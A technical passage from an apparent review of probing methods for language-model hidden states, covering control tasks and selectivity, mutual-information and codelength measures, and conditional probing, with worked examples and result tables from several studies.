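The share of baseline errors removed is misleading when the baseline makes very few errors. On 100 test items, an improvement from 98 to 99 per cent removes half the errors but is a difference of only one item. The share also depends on the choice of baseline. The Bloom probe removes 74 per cent of the errors made by the sentence-embedding classifier and 88 per cent of those expected from random guessing.

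Another problem is that the real ceiling may be below 100 per cent. Raimondi and Gabbrielli note that people also find it hard to distinguish neighbouring levels of Bloom's taxonomy consistently. If ambiguous labels limited the achievable accuracy to 95 per cent, the probe would have removed 17 of the 22 percentage points of avoidable error, or 77 per cent. Zhang and Bowman's part-of-speech data come from the Penn Treebank, where Manning found that taggers had stalled at about 97.3 per cent. With all the training data, Zhang and Bowman's trained network removed 50 per cent of the untrained network's avoidable errors if the ceiling is 100 per cent, but 89 per cent if it is 97.3 per cent.

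Whether a probe's lead over a baseline grows or shrinks between test sets can also depend on how the lead is measured. In Choo and colleagues' experiment, the probe's accuracy was 8 points higher than the best text classifier's on ordinary requests and 22 points higher on misleading ones. But it made 57 per cent fewer errors than the classifier on ordinary requests and only 36 per cent fewer on misleading ones. In log-odds, the lead barely changed, from 0.94 to 0.89. Reporting the accuracy of both the probe and the classifier on each test set is therefore safer than claiming that the lead grew or shrank.

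None of these measures shows how much of a probe's success comes from the concept. A probe may correct some of the text classifier's mistakes and make new ones, so it also helps to count the examples that only one of them gets right.

The baseline's score is an estimate, so its uncertainty carries over to the gap between the probe and the baseline. Braun estimated what surface differences alone would produce at each layer and subtracted that from the probe's results. Treating this baseline as exact gave one significant result (p = 0.0075). When Braun re-estimated the baseline with different data splits, the baseline alone varied more than the total variation the test had allowed for, and the p-value rose to 0.0745. Choo and colleagues compared the probe and the text classifier on the same requests and resampled the differences between them, which avoided treating the baseline as fixed.

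## Control tasks and selectivity

A shuffled-label baseline assigns labels to examples one at a time, which removes every regularity, so it can't show whether a probe succeeds by memorising words. A control task instead gives each word the same random label wherever it occurs, so a probe can learn the task only by recognising words. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced this method and an accompanying measure, selectivity.

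### How a control task works

Hewitt and Liang distinguish a word type, such as "run" in general, from its individual occurrences in a text. To build a control task for part-of-speech tagging, they drew one of the 45 tags at random for each word type, with probabilities that matched how often the tags occur in the data. They then gave every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever its context, and trained a new probe of the same design on the same hidden states. Selectivity is the difference between the two test accuracies:

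$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

For example, suppose a language has four words and three tags, and the text consists of "The dogs run" and "The run ended".

| Word | Real tag in "The dogs run" | Real tag in "The run ended" | Control label in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | determiner | determiner | verb |
| dogs | noun | (absent) | determiner |
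| run | verb | noun | noun |
| ended | (absent) | verb | noun |

Selectivity can be negative. A probe that detected only each word's identity could get all six control labels right but at most five of the six real tags, because "run" has two tags.

No probe can know the control label of a word that was absent from its training data. If a share $s$ of the test words also occurred in training, and guessing is right with probability $c$ on the others, the highest score that a probe can expect on the control task is

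$$s + (1-s)\,c$$

If the training data in the example doesn't include "ended", the probe has seen five of the six test words. With three equally likely labels, its highest expected score is $5/6 + 1/6 \times 1/3$, or about 89 per cent.

The method addresses what Hewitt calls the probe confounder problem, which he illustrates in *Designing and Interpreting Probes* with an invented language that has three parts of speech. A network's representations distinguish only two groups of words in this language. If the representations also encode each word's identity, a probe can memorise how to split one of the groups and so identify all three parts of speech.

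### Probes with equal accuracy and unequal selectivity

Hewitt and Liang probed the first layer of ELMo, using about 40,000 training sentences from the Penn Treebank. Besides tagging, they studied dependency edge prediction, in which the probe finds each word's grammatical parent. In "The dogs run", the parent of "dogs" is "run". For the control version, they randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: its parent is always the word itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last word.

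A linear probe cannot compare two words, so for dependencies they used a bilinear probe, which scores a pair of hidden states as $h_j^\top A h_i$, where $A$ is a weight matrix. They compared these probes with small neural networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. The table shows the results in per cent for the default settings, for 40 per cent dropout (which randomly switches off part of the input or hidden units during training), and for settings they chose using the control tasks.

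| Probe | Settings | Tagging | Control | Selectivity | Dependencies | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear | Default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Linear or bilinear | Dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| Linear or bilinear | Chosen | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| One hidden layer | Default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
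| One hidden layer | Dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
| One hidden layer | Chosen | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |

The default linear probe and the default neural network have nearly the same tagging accuracy, at 97.2 and 97.3 per cent. Both are close to the 97.3 per cent at which Manning found taggers had stopped improving on this dataset, so there was little room for a difference. But the neural network scores more than 21 points higher on the control task. It could learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its tagging accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo.

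The linear probe also memorised a lot. A small number of very common words make up much of any text, so a probe can score fairly high by learning just their labels. But the vocabulary contains many more word types than the hidden states have dimensions, and by Cover's theorem a linear classifier generally cannot fit random labels for that many points.

Selectivity is the difference between accuracies on two different tasks, so a selectivity of 26.0 does not mean that 26 points of the linear probe's accuracy come from grammar and the other 71.2 from memorisation. Zhang and Bowman's baseline, which gives each word its most frequent tag, was right 89.9 per cent of the time, so a tagger can score well above 71.2 per cent from the word alone. The control score measures how well the probe can memorise arbitrary labels, but it does not show how much of that ability the probe uses on the real task.

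The neural network's advantage in accuracy was larger for dependencies, at 3.3 points. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a bilinear probe may be unable to extract some information about sentence structure, so a neural network can be the better choice if researchers tune it for selectivity. But with default settings, the network learned the random rules slightly better than the grammar. The bilinear probe's lead in selectivity is also smaller than the paper's text implies, because the text gives the default probe a selectivity of 16.7, which is the figure for the version with dropout.

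They also examined the errors of ten linear probes and ten neural network probes. The neural networks were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment", but they often tagged "Systems" in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, which the dataset labels as singular. Hewitt and Liang tentatively suggest that a neural network can detect the plural ending and the proper name separately and then combine them, which a linear probe is less able to do. If so, the neural networks were making some distinctions themselves.

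### Which forms of regularisation helped

Researchers normally regularise a classifier to narrow the gap between its training and test accuracy. This does not necessarily stop the classifier from memorising words, because common words recur in the test set, where the memorised labels are still correct. Hewitt and Liang therefore tested how several methods affect selectivity.

Shrinking the hidden layer worked best for tagging. With 10 units instead of 1,000, the neural network's selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6, and its accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. Probing papers commonly used hidden layers of several hundred units, far more than the task required. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity for tagging, which suggests that a probe needs fewer examples to learn parts of speech than to memorise random labels. However, training on fewer sentences considerably reduced accuracy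 for dependencies.

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, was most useful for dependencies, where it raised the neural network's selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2 but lowered its accuracy by 1.8 points. The right strength was hard to predict. Stopping training early had little effect on tagging but helped the neural networks somewhat on dependencies.

Dropout, the most popular method at the time, did not reliably improve the selectivity of neural network probes. A dropout rate of 40 per cent slightly lowered their selectivity on tagging, and on dependencies it raised one network's selectivity by 1.4 points and lowered the other's. It improved the selectivity of the linear and bilinear probes. Hewitt and Liang write that their chosen settings beat dropout on selectivity in all cases, but the bilinear probe's selectivity was 16.7 with dropout and 7.9 with the chosen settings.

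### Comparing layers when accuracy is near its ceiling

Several earlier studies found that probes tag parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with default linear probes and added an untrained network, which had random weights but received ELMo's trained word vectors as input.

| Hidden states | Tagging accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
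|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Probes on layer 1 are 0.6 points more accurate than probes on layer 2 but 5.4 points less selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may be easier to read from layer 1, which is closer to the input, and that this may help the layer 1 probes. They also point out that probes on layer 2 are only 0.3 points more accurate than probes on the untrained network but 10.8 points more selective, and infer that the layer 2 probes must rely on something the network computed.

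Nearly all of these differences in selectivity come from the control task. Layer 2 is more selective than layer 1 because its control accuracy is 6.0 points lower, while its real-task accuracy is 0.6 points lower. Compared with the untrained network, its control accuracy is 10.5 points lower and its real-task accuracy is 0.3 points higher. When real-task accuracy stays near 97 per cent, selectivity is roughly 97 minus the control accuracy, so it mainly measures how hard it is to read word identity from the hidden states.

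This measurement doesn't settle which layer represents parts of speech better, because tagging needs less detail than the control task does. A probe has to distinguish "dog" from "cat" to give them different random labels, but it can usually tag both correctly as nouns without distinguishing them. If layer 2 blurs the differences between individual nouns, control accuracy falls, but a probe can still tag most words without using their context. Hewitt is more cautious in *Designing and Interpreting Probes* than in the paper, and writes that the result "merely reopens the question".

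The paper describes probes on layer 2 as more selective throughout, but the dependency task gives this less support. The bilinear probe's accuracy was 79.9 per cent on the untrained network, 89.7 on layer 1 and 84.5 on layer 2, well below any ceiling. Its selectivity was −4.3, 6.7 and 6.2 respectively, slightly higher on layer 1 than on layer 2. Only the neural network probe was more selective on layer 2, at 1.4 against −1.0 on layer 1.

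### Selectivity in newer models

Li and Subramani calculated selectivity for all 25 models in their study of inflection. Their data covered English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. They compared a linear probe with a neural network of 64 hidden units at every layer. For inflection, selectivity was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. The linear probe's results for BERT Base follow the same pattern as ELMo's (in per cent, with control accuracy calculated from the other two columns):

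| Depth in BERT Base | Inflection accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 93.4 | 58.6 | 34.8 |
| One quarter | 97.1 | 48.5 | 48.6 |
| Half | 97.7 | 42.1 | 55.6 |
| Three quarters | 96.6 | 37.0 | 59.6 |
| End | 95.1 | 34.2 | 60.9 |

In the second half of the network, accuracy falls by 2.6 points while selectivity rises by 5.3. The table shows more directly that individual words become harder to identify, though someone who looked only at selectivity might conclude that the last layer encodes inflection best. In Llama 3.1 8B, a more extreme case, inflection accuracy is already 91.2 per cent at the start of the network, but selectivity is only 4.1 points because the probe can learn random labels almost as well as real ones.

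Li and Subramani also trained probes to identify a word's lexeme, its dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked". In early layers, accuracy was high but selectivity was close to zero, and they conclude that surface correlations account for most of the accuracy. A simpler explanation is that identifying a lexeme is largely a matter of recognising words, so the real task closely resembles the control task. In Chinese, where words hardly inflect, nearly every word is its own lexeme, so the control task can hardly separate lexeme from word identity, and the linear probe's selectivity was within about 0.3 points of zero at every depth. In Russian, where one lexeme has many forms, selectivity reached 22 points.

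Their comparison of probes mostly agrees with Hewitt and Liang's. In the middle of BERT Base, the neural network probe was 0.6 points more accurate on inflection than the linear probe but 14 points less selective. There were exceptions in Turkish and in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In Qwen's first layer, the neural network probe was more selective than the linear probe (24.8 against 19.9 points), but its accuracy on the real task was only 66.6 per cent, compared with 91.3 for the linear probe. It had apparently trained badly and learned both tasks poorly. Higher selectivity is therefore an advantage only if accuracy on the real task stays high.

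Selectivity can also help explain why one classifier scores higher than another. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, examined methods that rank the numbers in a hidden state by how informative they are about a grammatical property. Researchers usually evaluate such a ranking by training a probe on only the highest-ranked numbers. The paper compared a linear probe with a Gaussian one, which assumes that each number follows a normal distribution. It tested both on 156 combinations of language, property and layer in multilingual BERT, and repeated the tests on XLM-R.

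The Gaussian probe was usually more accurate than the linear probe. With 10 numbers, it was significantly better on six of the seven rankings Antverg and Belinkov tried. But once the probes received enough numbers, the linear probe was more selective in every combination, in both models. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the Gaussian probe tends to memorise which words go with which labels. In many combinations, it did better with randomly chosen numbers, or even with the lowest-ranked ones, than the linear probe did with the top numbers from its own ranking. A high score in such a test can therefore reflect the classifier's ability to memorise rather than the quality of the ranking.

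They had already made memorisation harder by removing labels with fewer than 100 word types. This removed mostly function words, but the part-of-speech data still contained many, such as pronouns and determiners, and memorising those can help a probe considerably. In some combinations, the Gaussian probe was less accurate than always guessing the most common label, because the numbers did not follow a normal distribution. The linear probe was more consistent.

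### Control accuracy depends on the network too

Hewitt and Liang write that only the probe can learn a control task, which suggests that control accuracy measures the probe's capacity. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested that assumption on GPT-2. They argue that if it were true, a probe should do equally well on the control task whatever hidden states it receives.

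They compared two ordinary probes with a method in which the language model itself outputs the label. This method keeps the model's weights fixed and trains only a prefix, a series of vectors placed before the input. They then repeated the comparison on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Trained GPT-2: tagging | Trained GPT-2: control | Random GPT-2: tagging | Random GPT-2: control |
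|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained prefix | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Neural network | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Logistic regression | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Control accuracy dropped for all three methods when GPT-2's weights were random, so it depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe. The two ways of judging a method also gave conflicting results for the prefix. It had the lowest selectivity on trained GPT-2, at 19.8 points, which would make it the method most prone to memorising. But on random GPT-2, its accuracy was barely above the 12.6 per cent achieved by always guessing the most common tag, which would make it the method that learns least on its own.

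The objection is right about the common reading of control accuracy, but it applies less to selectivity as Hewitt and Liang use it. They define selectivity for a given probe on given hidden states, and their comparison of ELMo's layers requires control accuracy to vary with the hidden states. They also compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on both skill and materials. A researcher can still use selectivity to compare probes on one layer of one network. If both the probe and the network change, however, a difference in selectivity could come from either.

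Training also had opposite effects on control accuracy in the two papers. Control accuracy was lower on ELMo than on Hewitt and Liang's untrained network, but higher on trained GPT-2 than on random GPT-2. This is probably because Hewitt and Liang's untrained network still received ELMo's trained word vectors, which made words easy to tell apart, whereas Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's weights.

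### The lack of a natural threshold

A selectivity of 26 points is high compared with 4.5, but there is no theory of how high selectivity should be. The possible range depends on the number of labels, the amount of training data and the share of test words that also occur in training. Dependency edge prediction has lower selectivities than tagging partly because its control task has only three rules to learn, so selectivities for the two tasks are not comparable.

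One response is to use the control task only to reject results. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) did this with probes that predicted an object's colour, counting a prediction as correct if the right answer was among the probe's ten highest-ranked answers. For a Llama model, the score was 0.824 with real labels and 0.882 with control labels. Since there were only about eight colours, a probe could score well by ranking them all first, without any information about the object. The paper rejected this result and five similar ones. The rejection does not depend on the choice of threshold, because a probe that does no better with real labels than with random ones gives no evidence of decodability. The 0.058 difference is probably noise, since the two scores match 14 and 15 correct answers out of 17.

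Accepting a result because its selectivity is high is harder to justify. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) probed five versions of a model that processes images and text, to test whether the correct answer to a multiple-choice question could be decoded. All five had a selectivity above 25 points at one position, which the paper takes as evidence that the probe's capacity did not produce the result. But the paper also reports the probes' cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes. By that measure, the probes for three versions did worse than a classifier that always predicts the overall frequencies of the answers. These probes often picked the right answer but were too confident when they were wrong, which selectivity based on accuracy cannot detect.

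### When the test words are new

If no word type occurs in both the training and test sets, memorised labels don't help on the test set, and the control task can't be learned. The highest expected control accuracy is then chance, so selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus chance.

This seems to have happened in *Probing for Understanding of English Verb Classes and Alternations* (Yi, Bruno and colleagues, 2022), where probes predicted whether a verb can occur in constructions such as "sprayed the wall with paint". On BERT, the linear probe was 98.5 per cent accurate with a selectivity of 42.0 points, compared with 39.7 for neural network probes of similar accuracy. Yi and colleagues conclude that the linear probe is the better choice for this task.

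However, no verb appeared in both training and testing, so the probes could only guess the random labels of the test verbs. Of the 343 verbs, 29 per cent were positive. A probe that guesses "yes" at random for 29 per cent of verbs will be right $0.29^2 + 0.71^2$, or about 59 per cent, of the time. The control accuracies were 56.5 per cent for the linear probe and about 59 per cent for the neural networks. With 343 verbs, the standard error is 2.7 points, so the difference in selectivity is consistent with chance and is not evidence that the neural networks memorised more.

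In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) chose not to use a control task for this reason. They trained linear probes to predict how often a letter occurs in a word, and kept the words in the training and test sets separate. This split rules out memorising whole words, which is all a control task would have tested, but the probes could still use other cues such as word length, since longer words tend to contain more of any given letter.

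Subtracting a control score can even inflate the result. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) followed two Pythia models through training and probed them for statistics about short word sequences. It scored the probes by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse. The test sequences were absent from the training set, so the control probes had a negative $R^2$, which made selectivity higher than the real probe's score. For many tasks, the control score hardly changed as the models trained, and selectivity rose and fell with the real score. Replacing selectivity with the real score changed the paper's counts of tasks following each timing pattern by only one task per model.

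Here the control score was nearly constant, so differences in selectivity came mainly from accuracy on the real task. In the ELMo comparison, they came mainly from the control score because real-task accuracy barely varied. When a paper reports both scores, readers can see which one produced a difference in selectivity.

### Labels for whole prompts

Probes for truth, deception or harmful intent usually assign one label to a whole prompt. Most prompts occur only once, so they have no counterpart to word types. Many researchers give each prompt a random label instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes control tasks as random labels for inputs. *Cosine Misleads* likewise drew a random answer for each question.

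If the test prompts are new, this is the same as the shuffled-label baseline. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used a similar design on small networks trained on formal tasks, such as tracking whether a running count is odd or even. It gave each sequence the labels of another. For the odd-or-even task, control accuracy stayed between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent, while the real probes scored almost 100 per cent. The resulting selectivity of about 50 points adds only a check for label leakage to what the real accuracy already shows.

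The survey's claim that high selectivity indicates that the representation encodes the property itself does not hold for whole prompts, because random labels are unrelated to shortcut features as well as to the property. A probe that detects only alarming words can therefore have the highest possible selectivity.

Researchers can restore the original idea by giving a random label to each value of some other feature that recurs in both training and test data, such as position in the text. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took hidden states from a model's written reasoning and inserted them, one at a time, into a run in which the same model had to answer immediately. They labeled a hidden state positive if the model then answered correctly. Linear probes predicted this label with an average AUROC of 0.84 for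 Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B over 25 tasks.

Hidden states late in the reasoning may be more likely to contain the answer, so a probe might succeed by detecting position alone. A control task that gives each position a fixed random label can test how easily a probe memorises labels by position. This task does not test for other cues, such as whether the current token is a number.

The same approach could work for prompts if the suspected cue has many values, such as the prompt's first word or template, but it works badly for a cue with only two. If prompts are either questions or instructions and the labels are "harmful" and "harmless", there are four ways to assign labels to the two kinds of prompt. Two of them give both kinds the same label, which makes the control task trivial. If the cue predicts the real label perfectly, a third reproduces the real labels and the fourth reverses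 them, so the control probe learns the same distinction as the real one. Selectivity is then zero in every case, even if the hidden states also encode harmfulness.

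## Measuring how much information can be extracted and how easily

Selectivity penalises a probe for memorising words. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) objected in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that learning words is part of knowing a language. They also rejected the general preference for simple probes over more accurate ones.

### The data-processing argument

Pimentel and colleagues propose that a probe should measure the mutual information between the label $T$ and the hidden state $R$:

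$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

The entropy $H(T)$ is the average number of bits it takes to tell someone the label if they know only how common each label is. $H(T \mid R)$ is the average number it takes if they also know the hidden state. The difference is how much information the hidden state contains about the label.

A network computes its hidden states from the sentence $S$, so it can lose information about the label but can't add any. This is the data processing inequality, which Alain and Bengio had applied to the layers of image classifiers:

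$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;R)$$

Pimentel and colleagues also assume that no two sentences produce exactly the same hidden states. In principle, one could then recover the sentence from its hidden states, so BERT's hidden states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the text does. The same is true of an untrained network, provided that its hidden states differ for every sentence.

Nobody can compute $H(T \mid R)$ directly, but a probe gives an upper limit for it. The probe's average cross-entropy in bits, $H_q(T \mid R)$, can't be lower than $H(T \mid R)$, apart from chance variation in the test data. Therefore

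$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

and the probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the closest estimate. For English parts of speech, the tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits and the best probe on BERT had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits, so the hidden states contain at least 3.38 bits of information about the tag. A weaker probe would only have underestimated this amount. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a probe that finds the information in the hidden states.

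### Control functions

A control task changes the labels, whereas a control function changes the hidden states. Pimentel and colleagues replaced each hidden state with a vector that depends only on the word, which removes the influence of context. They call the resulting loss of information the gain:

$$G = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R)$$

Here $c$ is the control function. They estimated the gain by training one probe on BERT's hidden states and another on the word vectors, then subtracting the BERT probe's cross-entropy from the word-vector probe's. The word vectors came from fastText, which gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. For each estimate, they trained 50 neural networks with different settings and kept the one that did best on validation data.

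In English, BERT's gain over fastText was 0.16 bits, or 4.4 per cent of the entropy of the tags. Across 11 languages, the estimated gain was positive in only five and never exceeded 9 per cent. In Turkish it was −0.13 bits. The true gain can't be negative, so the probes must have failed to extract some of the information in BERT's hidden states. For predicting the grammatical relation between two words, the estimated gain was positive in every language and reached at most 12 per cent.

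### The case for measuring ease

An encrypted document contains the same information about its topic as the original, but a reader without the key can't use it. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, use this example to argue that probing should not aim to estimate mutual information. A network's processing is useful when it makes a property of a sentence easier to extract, even though it adds no information to the sentence.

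Pimentel and colleagues partly agree, writing that perfect probes would reveal how much context matters for a grammatical task, which is a fact about language and not about BERT. They therefore ask the field to define ease of extraction more rigorously. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) separates the amount of information from ease of extraction for another reason: a restricted probe can miss information that is present but hard to extract. A linear probe's failure is therefore not evidence that the information is absent.

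Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction between an informative hidden state and a probe that learns the task. They split a probe's cross-entropy into three parts:

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's predictions $q$ are from the best possible predictions $p$. A probe can therefore have a low cross-entropy because the hidden states are informative or because the probe has learned to predict well from them.

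They also show that estimating mutual information with control tasks or with control functions leads to nearly the same error. In both cases, the error depends on the difference between the real probe's divergence and the control probe's. The error's other terms don't depend on the hidden states.

This equivalence assumes that the control labels are independent of the hidden states and that the control vectors are independent of the real labels. The original methods meet neither condition. Hewitt and Liang's control labels depend on the word, so a probe can predict many of them from the hidden states. Pimentel and colleagues' control vectors still identify the word, which often determines its part of speech.

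Zhu and Rudzicz also compared the two criteria on more than 10,000 probe configurations. The rank correlation between selectivity and gain was 0.16 in English, 0.14 in Spanish and 0.09 in French. Correlations this low mean the two criteria would often choose different probes. Zhu and Rudzicz still describe the agreement as high, because the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion correlated about as weakly, at 0.06 to 0.18.

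### Codelength

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures ease of extraction in bits. In its setup, Alice has the hidden states and the labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels. If both have a probe that gives the correct label a probability of $p$, Alice can send that label in $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit when $p = 0.5$ and about 0.03 bits when $p = 0.98$. The codelength is the number of bits needed to send all the labels, plus the bits needed to give Bob the probe.

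The online code covers that cost without sending any weights. Alice sends a first block of $t_1$ labels without using a probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each if there are $K$ possible labels. She and Bob then train identical probes on this block, using the same seed. Alice uses the probe to send the next block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on until block $S$:

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} \; \sum_{i \in B_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{j-1}(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

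Here $x_i$ is the hidden state of example $i$, $y_i$ is its label, $B_j$ is the $j$-th block, and $q_{j-1}$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before it. If a probe learns from few examples, the labels in later blocks take fewer bits to encode.

For example, suppose Alice has 800 binary labels and trains probes on layers A and B of a network. Both probes eventually reach 98 per cent accuracy, but the one on layer B needs more data. If a probe with accuracy $a$ always assigns probability $a$ to the label it predicts, encoding each label takes an average of $-a\log_2 a - (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$ bits.

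| Labels sent | Training examples so far | Accuracy on layer A | Bits | Accuracy on layer B | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | no probe | 100 | no probe | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 98 per cent | 14 | 60 per cent | 97 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 98 per cent | 28 | 80 per cent | 144 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 98 per cent | 57 | 98 per cent | 57 |
| Total | | | 199 | | 398 |

The final accuracies are equal, but layer B needs twice as many bits. The choice of blocks matters, because the two codelengths would also have been equal if both probes had reached 98 per cent after the first 100 examples.

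The alternative is a variational code, in which Alice sends the probe explicitly. Training then produces a probability distribution over the weights, $\beta$, instead of fixed values. The codelength is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\sum_i \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\alpha$ is a distribution that Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand. The first term is the cost of the probe and the second is the cost of the labels. Voita and Titov's version also removes unnecessary units from the probe during training. Starting from two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, a part-of-speech probe on ELMo's first layer kept 55 and 35 units, while the probe for the control task kept 272 and 260.

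### Codelength compared with accuracy and selectivity

Voita and Titov tested codelength on Hewitt and Liang's tagging task and its control task. Their default probe was a neural network with two hidden layers, so these results are not for linear probes. The table shows accuracy in per cent and online codelength in thousands of bits. Layer 0 is ELMo's word vectors.

| ELMo layer | Tagging accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity | Tagging codelength | Control codelength |
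|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | −2.6 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 5.6 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 7.9 | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0, the probe predicted random labels more accurately than real tags, but the random labels took far more bits to encode. Layers 1 and 2 differ by only 0.2 points in tagging accuracy, but the tags take 20 per cent more bits to encode from layer 2. Codelength therefore ranks layer 1 above layer 2, the reverse of their ranking by selectivity, which again depends mainly on the control task. Subtracting the tagging codelength from the control codelength, as selectivity does with accuracies, would again rank layer 2 higher.

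Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with ten probe architectures, which had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. On layer 0, control accuracy was higher than tagging accuracy for eight of the ten probes, but the control codelength was always longer than the tagging codelength. On layer 1, selectivity ranged from 5.0 to 15.6 points, while the tagging codelength stayed between 87,000 and 96,000 bits. The tagging codelength was shorter on layer 1 than on layer 2 for all ten probes. Control codelengths varied more, from 477,000 to 790,000 bits on layer 1.

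Changing the seed also changed how the layers ranked by accuracy. With one seed, the probe scored 97.48 per cent on layer 1 and 97.31 on layer 2. With another, it scored 97.38 and 97.48. The two layers' codelengths were clearly separated with all five seeds.

Codelength also showed a larger difference between trained and untrained networks than accuracy did. In a second tagging experiment, accuracy on layer 1 was 97.8 per cent with ELMo and 95.7 per cent with a copy that had random weights above the word vectors. The codelength was 192,000 bits for ELMo and 294,000 bits for the untrained copy.

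Voita and Titov report that the online and variational codes agree, but in their results the codes agree on large differences and not always on small ones. For recognising names, layer 2 was slightly better than layer 1 by the online code and slightly worse by the variational code. For deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, layer 2 of the trained network needed fewer bits than the untrained copy by the online code (55,000 against 65,000) but more by the variational code (56,800 against 54,300).

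A codelength combines how fast a probe learns with how well it predicts once trained. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by subtracting from the codelength the bits the final model would need to encode the same number of new labels. In the example with 800 labels, each final probe would need about 113 bits, which leaves an excess of 86 bits for layer A and 285 for layer B. Donoway and colleagues designed this measure for fine-tuning, to distinguish training that brings out an ability a language model already has from training that teaches a new one.

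### What hidden states add to a baseline

A hidden state can score lower than a baseline even if it contains information the baseline lacks. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 words have only one possible tag and the other 100 have two equally likely tags. A probe on the word vectors gets 950 right. Suppose also that a hidden state records only the tags of the 100 ambiguous words, which is exactly the information the word vectors lack. If half of the other 900 words are nouns, a probe that guesses "noun" for all of them gets 450 of those right, plus the 100 ambiguous words, for a total of 550. The usual comparison, which subtracts the baseline's accuracy from the hidden state's, gives −40 points.

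Hewitt and colleagues propose conditional probing, which gives both probes the baseline word vector. One probe also receives a row of zeros, and the other receives the hidden state. In this example the probes get 950 and 1,000 words right, so the hidden state adds 5 percentage points.

Hewitt and colleagues base the method on a theory of usable information that Xu and colleagues published in 2020. It replaces the best possible prediction with the best prediction by a chosen family of functions $V$, such as all linear classifiers:

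$$H_V(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[R](Y)\big]$$

Here $Y$ is the label, $f[R](Y)$ is the probability that classifier $f$ gives to the correct label, and "inf" means the lowest value that any classifier in the family can approach. The usable information in $R$ is $H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid R)$. If $V$ contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, a network can create usable information by making a property easier to read, just as decryption makes a document's topic readable. What the hidden state $R$ adds to a baseline $B$ is

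$$I_V(R \to Y \mid B) = H_V(Y \mid B) - H_V(Y \mid B, R)$$

The group used linear probes on ELMo and RoBERTa, with each network's own word vectors as the baseline. For ELMo, the usual comparison gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information beyond the word vectors in layer 1 and 0.16 in layer 2. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, halving the gap between the layers.

The change was clearer in RoBERTa, which has 12 layers. The table shows how many bits of uncertainty about the part of speech remained, so lower is better.

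| RoBERTa layer | Hidden state alone | Hidden state and word vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.145 | 0.141 |
| 4 | 0.117 | 0.109 |
| 8 | 0.129 | 0.108 |
| 11 | 0.154 | 0.111 |
| 12 | 0.161 | 0.116 |

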